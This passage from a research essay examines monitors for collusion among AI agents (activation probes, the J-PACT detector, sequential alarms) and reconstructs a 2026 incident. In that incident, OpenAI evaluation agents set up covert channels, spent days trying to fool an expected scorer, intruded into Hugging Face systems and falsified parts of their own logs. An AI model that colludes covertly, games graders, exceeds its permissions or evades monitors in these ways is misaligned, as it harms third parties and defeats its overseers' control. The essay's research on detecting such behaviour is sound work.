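| Colluders and decliners, full text (AUROC) | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Colluders and decliners, instruction removed (AUROC) | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Free choosers who joined and who refused (AUROC) | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Attempts caught before the vote at 1% false alarms | 86% | 45% |

The activations therefore contain some information about the decision, but not enough for a reliable alarm. The detector that caught 45% was trained with extra honest examples, and the version without them caught 19%. Training on more joiners barely helped. The detector's worst false alarms were on honest agents that had coordinated in private, which suggests that it partly detects agreement rather than secrecy.

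The last pitfall is an unfair comparison with monitors that read text. In 57% of the committee attempts, no colluder argued for the target option in public before the vote, so the conversation contained almost nothing to find. The best reader of public positions that Mohsin and Rahman could build caught 5% of attempts, while the probe caught 86%, but the probe was mostly detecting the instruction, which the text monitor could not see. The missed attempts were also less dangerous than average, since most of them failed.

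Detecting an instruction is still useful when the monitor cannot see the instruction itself, for instance because an attacker slipped it into an agent's input. The probes can also detect a goal that no prompt mentions. Mohsin and Rahman trained some agents on colluders' replies with the instruction removed, and these agents voted for the target option 96% of the time in a pilot. The stronger probe separated them from agents trained on honest coordinators' replies with an AUROC of 0.995. Some of that separation may come from traces the training replies left in the model rather than from a goal. At its usual threshold, the stronger probe also raised false alarms on 21% of the honest groups, while the decision probe raised none but caught only 14% of the colluding groups.

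### Concepts that only two agents share

Probes like these need labelled examples of collusion, which exist only for schemes that somebody has anticipated. *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space* (Molinari and Bettineschi, 2026) avoids labels by looking for concepts that two agents share with each other but with no other agent.

They use the Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into words. The lens measures how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ would change the activations at the last layer, averaged over many prompts. The table $W_U$, which the model uses to turn its last activations into scores for words, then does the same for the earlier ones:

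$$\text{word scores} = W_U J_\ell h_\ell, \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right].$$

The highest-scoring words are those the model is disposed to output, whether or not it does. The J-space contains the activations that one can build from a few of these word directions.

In the Core scenarios, 86 of 100 colluders had a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse among the top ten words in their activations just before they replied, compared with 33 of the same agents when they had honest instructions. This probably overstates the gap, because Molinari and Bettineschi chose the words partly because they were common in those colluders' activations. The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the second pitfall applies.

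Their detector, J-PACT, doesn't use the word list. It breaks each agent's activations down into at most 25 word directions and calculates the share $z_{i,c}$ that concept $c$ has in agent $i$. For agents $i$ and $j$ in a group of $N$, it then computes

$$r_{ij,c} = \max\left(0,\; g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \neq i,j}\left(g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c}\right)\right), \qquad g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}}.$$

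Suppose "liver" has a share of 0.10 in all four members of a committee. Every pair then has a $g$ of 0.10, so the subtraction leaves a contrast of zero. If "donor" has shares of 0.16 and 0.09 in two members and zero in the others, those two have a $g$ of 0.12, and the subtraction removes nothing, so their contrast is 0.12. J-PACT averages each pair's contrasts over concepts, layers and turns, and gives the group the score of its highest-scoring pair.

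Across four models, J-PACT reached an average AUROC of 0.92 on Core and 0.99 on Stego, compared with 0.99 and 1.00 for NARCBench's probes. On Core, its score rose from 0.78 after one round of observation to 0.92 after three. On Transfer, it did no better than chance, at 0.52, while the probes reached 0.73. J-PACT assumes that honest agents have the same role, but in Transfer a programmer and a tester share concepts simply because of their jobs.

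With four agents, the method cannot identify which of two pairs is colluding. The same four links connect agents 1 and 2 to agents 3 and 4, so the method subtracts the same amount for both pairs. When J-PACT flagged a Core run, it divided the agents into the correct pairs 99% of the time.

J-PACT's readings on Core come from the rounds before the vote, so the outcome cannot explain its success there, but the secret instructions might. Two colluders have read similar instructions and talked in private, so they would share concepts even if both had then refused to collude. Molinari and Bettineschi did not test agents that refused. They do have better evidence that models use these concepts. In the blackjack task, they swapped two of the concepts inside the player that receives the secret information, and the share of low card counts it misread as high rose from 2% to 57%. Swapping random words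 had no such effect.

### From four rounds to several days

A committee that talks for four rounds needs almost no long-range planning. The experimenter gives the colluders their goal, and they can start on it at once. In Mohsin and Rahman's tests, the alarm usually went off in the same round that the instruction arrived. This result does not show whether a probe could detect a plan days before agents act on it.

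To show that, researchers would need many groups with the same goal, the same tools and several days to work, some of which form a joint plan while others improvise. They would have to use a method other than the monitor, such as forced deviations, to determine which groups had a plan. They could then measure how well the monitor separates the two kinds an hour, a day and three days before the step that depends on the plan. If the monitor's AUROC were 0.95 an hour ahead and 0.5 a day ahead, it would be detecting preparation for the next action rather than a long plan.

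Memory makes such a test harder to design. Activations last only for one call, so an agent that plans to act on Thursday has to recover the plan from its notes, and a different agent may carry it out. A probe might then detect the note, just as NARCBench's probe detects the instruction. Mohsin and Rahman removed the instruction, but removing the note could also remove the plan, because the agent may have no other copy. It would be better to compare agents that read the note and follow it with agents that read the same note and abandon the plan.

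False alarms also accumulate. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate that checks an honest group every hour for three days has about a 50% chance of raising at least one false alarm, if the checks are independent. Rose and colleagues describe a remedy, which they have not yet tested on a large scale. The monitor starts with a total of $W_0 = 1$ and multiplies it after each check by a number $e_t$ that measures the new evidence:

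$$W_t = e_t W_{t-1}, \qquad \text{alarm if } W_t \geq \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

If nobody is colluding, $e_t$ must average no more than 1, given everything the monitor has already seen. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most $\alpha$, however long the group works. With $\alpha$ at 1%, the total has to reach 100 to raise an alarm, which takes twelve checks if each one multiplies the total by 1.5. An agent that rereads the same note every hour gives the monitor little new evidence, so most later checks of that agent should leave the total almost unchanged.

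Large groups are also harder to check, because four agents form six pairs but a hundred form 4,950, and a plan may involve any number of agents. J-PACT fails when agents have different roles, as they usually will. Most groups that plan for days do so openly and for the goal they were given, so a collusion detector can't serve as a detector of joint plans, and researchers would have to include such teams among the honest examples. Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe already made its worst mistakes on honest agents that had made private agreements, and nearly every agent will have made one during a job that lasts several days.

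## A reconstructed case: OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026

The records of one real incident come close to what a test of long-range monitoring would need: many agents, several days of work, and transcripts that include the agents' reasoning. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity tasks. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but they found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them used the resulting message board, and about 700 took part in an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

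### What happened

On 7 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks.

Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task left a request for ideas in a software store that all the agents shared. Others answered, and within a few hours more than 50 agents were posting. They soon worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes the benchmark, which led them to expect that a scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to fool this check. OpenAI wasn't running one, so an agent could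 have submitted its flag and received full marks.

This search led to the intrusion. Agents used leaked credentials and software flaws to get into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July, and some also falsified small parts of the records of their own actions. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its agents were responsible.

### Reconstructing who worked with whom

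The fullest account of the coordination is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it could remove non-public information from what they published.

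OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Most of the entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators had about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

The investigators' first set of transcripts was far from complete. OpenAI had picked about 285 by searching for signs of the intrusion, and when the investigators looked for the agents that had posted 15 messages about the attack, they found only three. OpenAI then supplied a larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete this set was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had AI agents look for the action that posted each one. They found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. Wijk and colleagues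 conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one miss in 100, the true share could be as low as about 95%, but the check makes it unlikely that a large group of agents is missing.

The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from the points where an agent checked the time. In a test, the median error was about 12 seconds. Where agents rarely checked the time, the estimates could be off by hours, so some claims about who acted first are uncertain.

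They then ran twelve classifier sweeps. In each, GPT-5.6 Sol searched all the transcripts for one type of behaviour, such as helping another agent without any benefit to itself, and rated each example from 1 to 5. Other AI agents read the highest-rated examples and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. One sweep produced the figure of 700 attackers. The investigators also drew trees of assignments for 30 randomly chosen agents, following each job back through the agents that had passed it on.

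### What the investigators could have missed

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they were studying, and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data in an early figure, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. The AI analysts also tended to adopt the outlook of the agent whose transcript they were reading. Wijk and colleagues warn that this may have made the coordination look more impressive than it was, a serious bias when looking for a joint plan. They also could not rule out that the AI analysts had lied.

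The records are incomplete because agents also communicated elsewhere and system resets erased parts of many transcripts. Around 7% of the transcripts contain falsified entries, although those the investigators found were all small, obvious tests.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July and excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also had no access to the research model that about 95% of the agents ran on, so they couldn't replay an episode with one thing changed.

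For joint planning, the most serious gap is that the investigators had no time to read or use much of the output from two sweeps, one for large joint projects and one for team structures. They describe the teamwork mainly through examples, many of which AI analysts had picked out as interesting. Such examples can show that something happened but are poor evidence of how often it did.

### A coordinator, a handover and rules

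The attempts to fool the scorer have most of the features of a joint plan. About ten hours after the board opened, a new agent introduced itself to the board's founder and asked for the founder's notes. It had the same task as the founder but far more of its budget left. The founder sent it a file of findings, reasoning that the new agent could take over the research.

The newcomer, PHASEONE[big], became the group's main coordinator. ("Big" replaces a part of the name that OpenAI removed.) It reasoned that it should find a way to delegate and not own everything itself, and went on to send hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became active. Of the 30 sampled agents, 9 had received work that originated with it,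 sometimes through other agents that had passed on part of a job.

PHASEONE[big] had a lot of influence, but it didn't control the group. Other agents sent about nine in ten assignments. Because the sample was only 30, the share of agents that received work from PHASEONE[big] could be anywhere from a sixth to a half. It also couldn't start or interrupt other agents, as a commercial orchestrator can, and they did what it asked by choice.

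To avoid spoiling one another's work, agents marked shared resources with words such as HOLD, VETO and "owner". In one case, a file that a project depended on disappeared while its owner was not responding. A teammate had its own copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It looked at what another agent had done in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and left the file alone. This is good evidence of a joint plan, because the teammate repaired another agent's part of the work after an unexpected failure.

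The rules also sometimes stopped agents from doing what they wanted. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and first asked the board for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first agent dropped the idea. At other times the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and went ahead when none did. Another complained that somebody had overwritten its work despite a HOLD.

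Some agents risked their own tasks for the group. One volunteered to try to force a system reset, announced its method and never reported back. Others posted warnings on the board not to repeat the test. A second agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its task, tried to put it off for two hours, and seems to have gone ahead after a teammate urged it to keep its promise.

These sacrifices were often smaller than they appear. Many volunteers had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to fail them for it, so they thought they had little to lose. Another agent, which had more at stake, proposed leaving behind small programs that would report on the scorer after an agent's run ended, and several others tried this. But it removed its own program minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

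The agents clearly had similar goals, but it's harder to show that they had a common one. A general way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent with an impossible task, so even an agent that cared only about its own score had a reason to share discoveries and collect other agents' results. The best evidence against purely private goals comes from agents near the end of their budgets. Several passed on their notes or set up experiments whose results they would never see. Some wrote in their reasoning that this would help only their peers.

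### What nobody planned

The message board became a meeting place for hundreds of agents, but no agent designed it as one. Its founder had been creating test entries in the software store to see what it could do there, and did not think of using one to ask for help until seven hours after the first. When replies came, the founder assumed that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, and did not realise that they had copied the founder. It also did not know that other agents had started a separate board about five hours before its first message. Each message prompted more messages, as a termite's building material prompts more building, without any agent having the result in mind.

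Mailboxes developed in a similar way. On the evening of 9 July, one agent found the main list too long and created a personal mailbox, but nobody used the mailbox. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and told its partners how to leave messages there. One partner left a message after another five hours. A third agent then saw a later mailbox, noted the "new convention" and created its own, which eventually held 124 entries.

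The second inventor thought about introducing a convention, so the convention was not purely emergent. It planned for a few partners to use its mailbox, but no agent seems to have planned the convention's spread to the rest of the board. The two agents may have invented the same thing only because they share a model.

The turn towards Hugging Face was much faster. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract data from the company's systems, and another reproduced it and posted the method. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects. Wijk and colleagues examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Among these, participation rose from about 20% to over 90%, although some joined only briefly.

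The essay *The Hugging Face cascade* explains this as a threshold effect, in which each agent joins once it sees enough others acting. Suppose one agent in a group of 500 will attack alone, a second will attack once one other has, a third once two have, and so on. All 500 end up attacking. If the second agent instead waits for two others, only the first attacks, though the two groups are almost identical. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) also models the incident at the population level, with each agent responding to the others' average behavior rather than to particular partners.

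A simpler explanation fits the facts about as well. Hundreds of copies of the same model read the same announcement, and most of them had the same use for it. To tell the two explanations apart, an investigator could compare agents that read the announcement when few others had joined with agents that read it when hundreds had. If both groups were equally likely to join, the number of agents that had already joined made little difference. Under either explanation, the mass move could have happened without any agent planning it.

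Planning resumed once the agents were there. Several of them took on coordinating roles and divided the intrusion into what they called lanes. The incident therefore combined planned and unplanned parts:

| Part of the incident | Best classification | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The message board | Emergent | It grew from one request for help, and the founder misunderstood how it had spread |
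| The handover of notes | Planned by two agents | One asked for the notes, and the other decided to pass on its research |
| The projects to fool the scorer | Several overlapping joint plans | Assignments, owners and repairs served a similar aim |
| Personal mailboxes | One agent's plan, then unplanned spread | Later agents copied mailboxes they had seen |
| The turn to Hugging Face | Mostly unplanned | Hundreds of agents switched after one public discovery |
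| The later stages of the intrusion | Partly planned | Coordinators assigned agents to lanes |

### Why agents joined, and how far ahead they looked

Wijk and colleagues had AI analysts label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour of 11 July. An agent could have several reasons:

| Reason in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
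| A solution to its task, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program it had to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The analysts gave the average agent between three and four labels, which suggests that they applied them generously, and the investigators did not check the labels in detail. Still, three-quarters of the agents apparently joined without mentioning an assignment or a division of labour. Most of the reasons would also make sense for an agent acting alone.

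The agents' motive is disputed. According to *Deviant Machines* (2026), Hugging Face's analysis suggests that agents expected to find solutions there and wanted to cheat, while METR's emphasises curiosity about the scorer. A later account from OpenAI reports that most agents already had the right flag but wrote that the grader would also require the intended method. Solutions alone would have helped these agents little, so curiosity about the scorer is the more convincing main motive. Records of other runs could have helped agents both find solutions and learn about the scorer, which may be why the labels overlap so much.

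The group kept trying to fool the scorer for just over three days, from late on 8 July until early on 12 July, while individual agents came and went. The clearest example of a sustained project is the programs that reported on the scorer. An agent proposed them on 9 July, and the first few showed that the idea could work. Interest faded until PHASEONE[big] read the early reports and appointed agents to recruit volunteers. The volunteers' attempts failed throughout 10 July, but early on 11 July one of them sent back a detail of how the scorer ran, with help from at least half a dozen others. Later agents used this detail in their own experiments, so the coupling gap between the first reports and the work built on them was up to two days.

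There is also some evidence of lookahead. Many agents could have seen the flag for their task immediately but avoided it, and some warned newcomers to avoid it too. They did this because they expected the scorer to find the flag in their transcripts at the end, which might be days away. They were wrong about the scorer, but they were still acting on a consequence they expected much later.

The agents showed much less foresight in the intrusion itself. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often had no clear account of how it would help them. One of the intrusion's main coordinators reasoned that other agents' records might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left. PHASEONE[big] hoped that Hugging Face's systems might supply the programs that the agents had to attack, though it thought this unlikely. It seemed to lose interest when nobody found a connection. An agent that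 gathers information in the hope of finding something useful doesn't need to plan far ahead, even if the search lasts for days, though gathering information can also be a sensible step in a long plan.

It's also unclear how much the group gained from working together. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single long-running agent probably could not have. A single agent certainly could not have done some of the experiments, because another agent had to be running to read the result. But the agents had found no general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, and the investigators could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

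### When many runs stopped at once

At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment. All eleven agents that the AI analysts had identified as the main coordinators of the intrusion were gone by early that day, and activity fell sharply.

This resembles an experiment that removes a group's leaders, but it doesn't establish that the intrusion depended on them. Many ordinary members stopped too, so the fall could simply reflect the loss of workers. The agents had also found little at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer, which gave the remaining agents a reason to move on. To separate these explanations, an investigator would have to compare how much each surviving agent did before and after the others stopped, and check whether survivors took over jobs the coordinators had left unfinished.

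The timing cannot show that the group agreed to stop, either, though the volume of messages alone might suggest a planned withdrawal. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed the runs, because so many ended together and they had not seen agents discuss stopping at that point. They did not examine the ends of the transcripts to confirm this. If they are right, the agents probably had no chance to finish what they were preparing, so their failure to fool the scorer is weak evidence about whether a longer plan would have worked.

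The intrusion did continue without those eleven agents. OpenAI's timeline includes further access to Hugging Face's systems later on 12 July and on 13 July. A new coordinator appeared on 13 July. Agents had accidentally impersonated one another, so it introduced cryptographic signatures that let others check who had sent an instruction. By the end of the day, 19 agents had adopted them. The remaining agents could evidently still organise themselves, though they also had the tools and notes that earlier agents had left on the board.

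Material that agents leave behind can connect them with other agents over a long time, even without a plan. OpenAI found that on 19 July, agents running on a different model recovered material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used it to regain access there. The coupling gap was about six days, but nothing suggests that the earlier agents had expected anyone to need the material.

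### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI traces much of the behaviour to training. It had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents improvised their own channels when the tool was switched off. Typically, one agent left a note in a shared place as a reminder or a test, and another found it and inferred that other agents were present. Training then reinforced this communication. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as sharing data, rose sharply.

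Agents first built a message board in the software store in May. OpenAI replaced the store on 6 July, which erased the messages, but within about two days agents found a different way to leave messages in the new store. They could not have got a plan for this from the old board. A tendency learned in training, like the wasp's inherited routine, is a better explanation.

Impossible tasks gave the agents a common reason to look for help. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about

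$$\frac{0.93/0.22}{0.07/0.78} \approx 47$$

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved. Agents with a larger allowance for reasoning were also more likely to join the board.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier caused by a rare combination of circumstances. In its preliminary tests, the system prompt and software of its commercial coding product cut the tendency to attack outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. This is useful evidence that the tendency depends heavily on the setting, but OpenAI designed the tests after the incident, chose which results to publish, and has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the company did not publish the agents' exact prompt. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions were to use only the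 specified weakness. They found no sign that a person told these agents to work together during the evaluation.

An outside experiment supports OpenAI's explanation. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, divided the incident into four steps and tried to reproduce each one with publicly available models, running each model 64 times per step. Getting a model to ask other agents for help was much harder than eliciting the other steps, but it happened far more often when the researchers added a sentence to the prompt saying the model had been trained to collaborate. That sentence is only a rough substitute for training, and the researchers tested one real agent at a time among simulated ones. Their results help explain why an agent might ask others for help, but can't show whether a group would then form a joint plan.

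### The word "swarm"

Commentators soon disagreed about how to describe the agents. Rao's *Walter Mitty effects in AI incident* sets out two extreme readings, one in which the agents founded an early machine civilisation with institutions and a culture, and another in which badly isolated software and careless permissions led to an ordinary security failure. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticises the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel for language of the first kind, such as "civilizations" and "conspiracy". Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, argues in the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that talk of the models' autonomy or intent helps OpenAI avoid responsibility.

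Khlaaf is right that OpenAI was responsible for isolating its agents. Bad security explains how the agents were able to exchange messages, but it doesn't explain what they used those messages to do. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?* (2026), Newport described agent swarms as essentially a way for an orchestrator to manage prompts. He later added that this description fits ordinary coding products but is misleading about the Hugging Face attack.

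A joint plan needs a common goal, but it makes no difference whether the agents chose that goal or a developer gave it to them. Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* objects that the agents had no goals of their own and only served the one they were assigned, which may be true but doesn't rule out a joint plan.

In CBS News' *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, the AI safety researcher David Krueger compares such a group to a colony of bees that may be better seen as having a single mind. Understanding AI defends the word "swarm" because most of the agents were copies of one model working together. The word is a fair description of the rush to Hugging Face, but it fits less well with agents that handed over notes, asked for consent, vetoed one another's proposals, backed out of promises and needed signatures to prove which of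 them was speaking.

The agents also called themselves a swarm and a collective. *When models identify as a swarm* argues that this deserves attention because the way a model describes itself can influence how it behaves. Using the word "swarm" could have had such an effect here, for instance by making an agent more willing to risk its task for the others. But an agent may also use the word only because it is imitating its training data.
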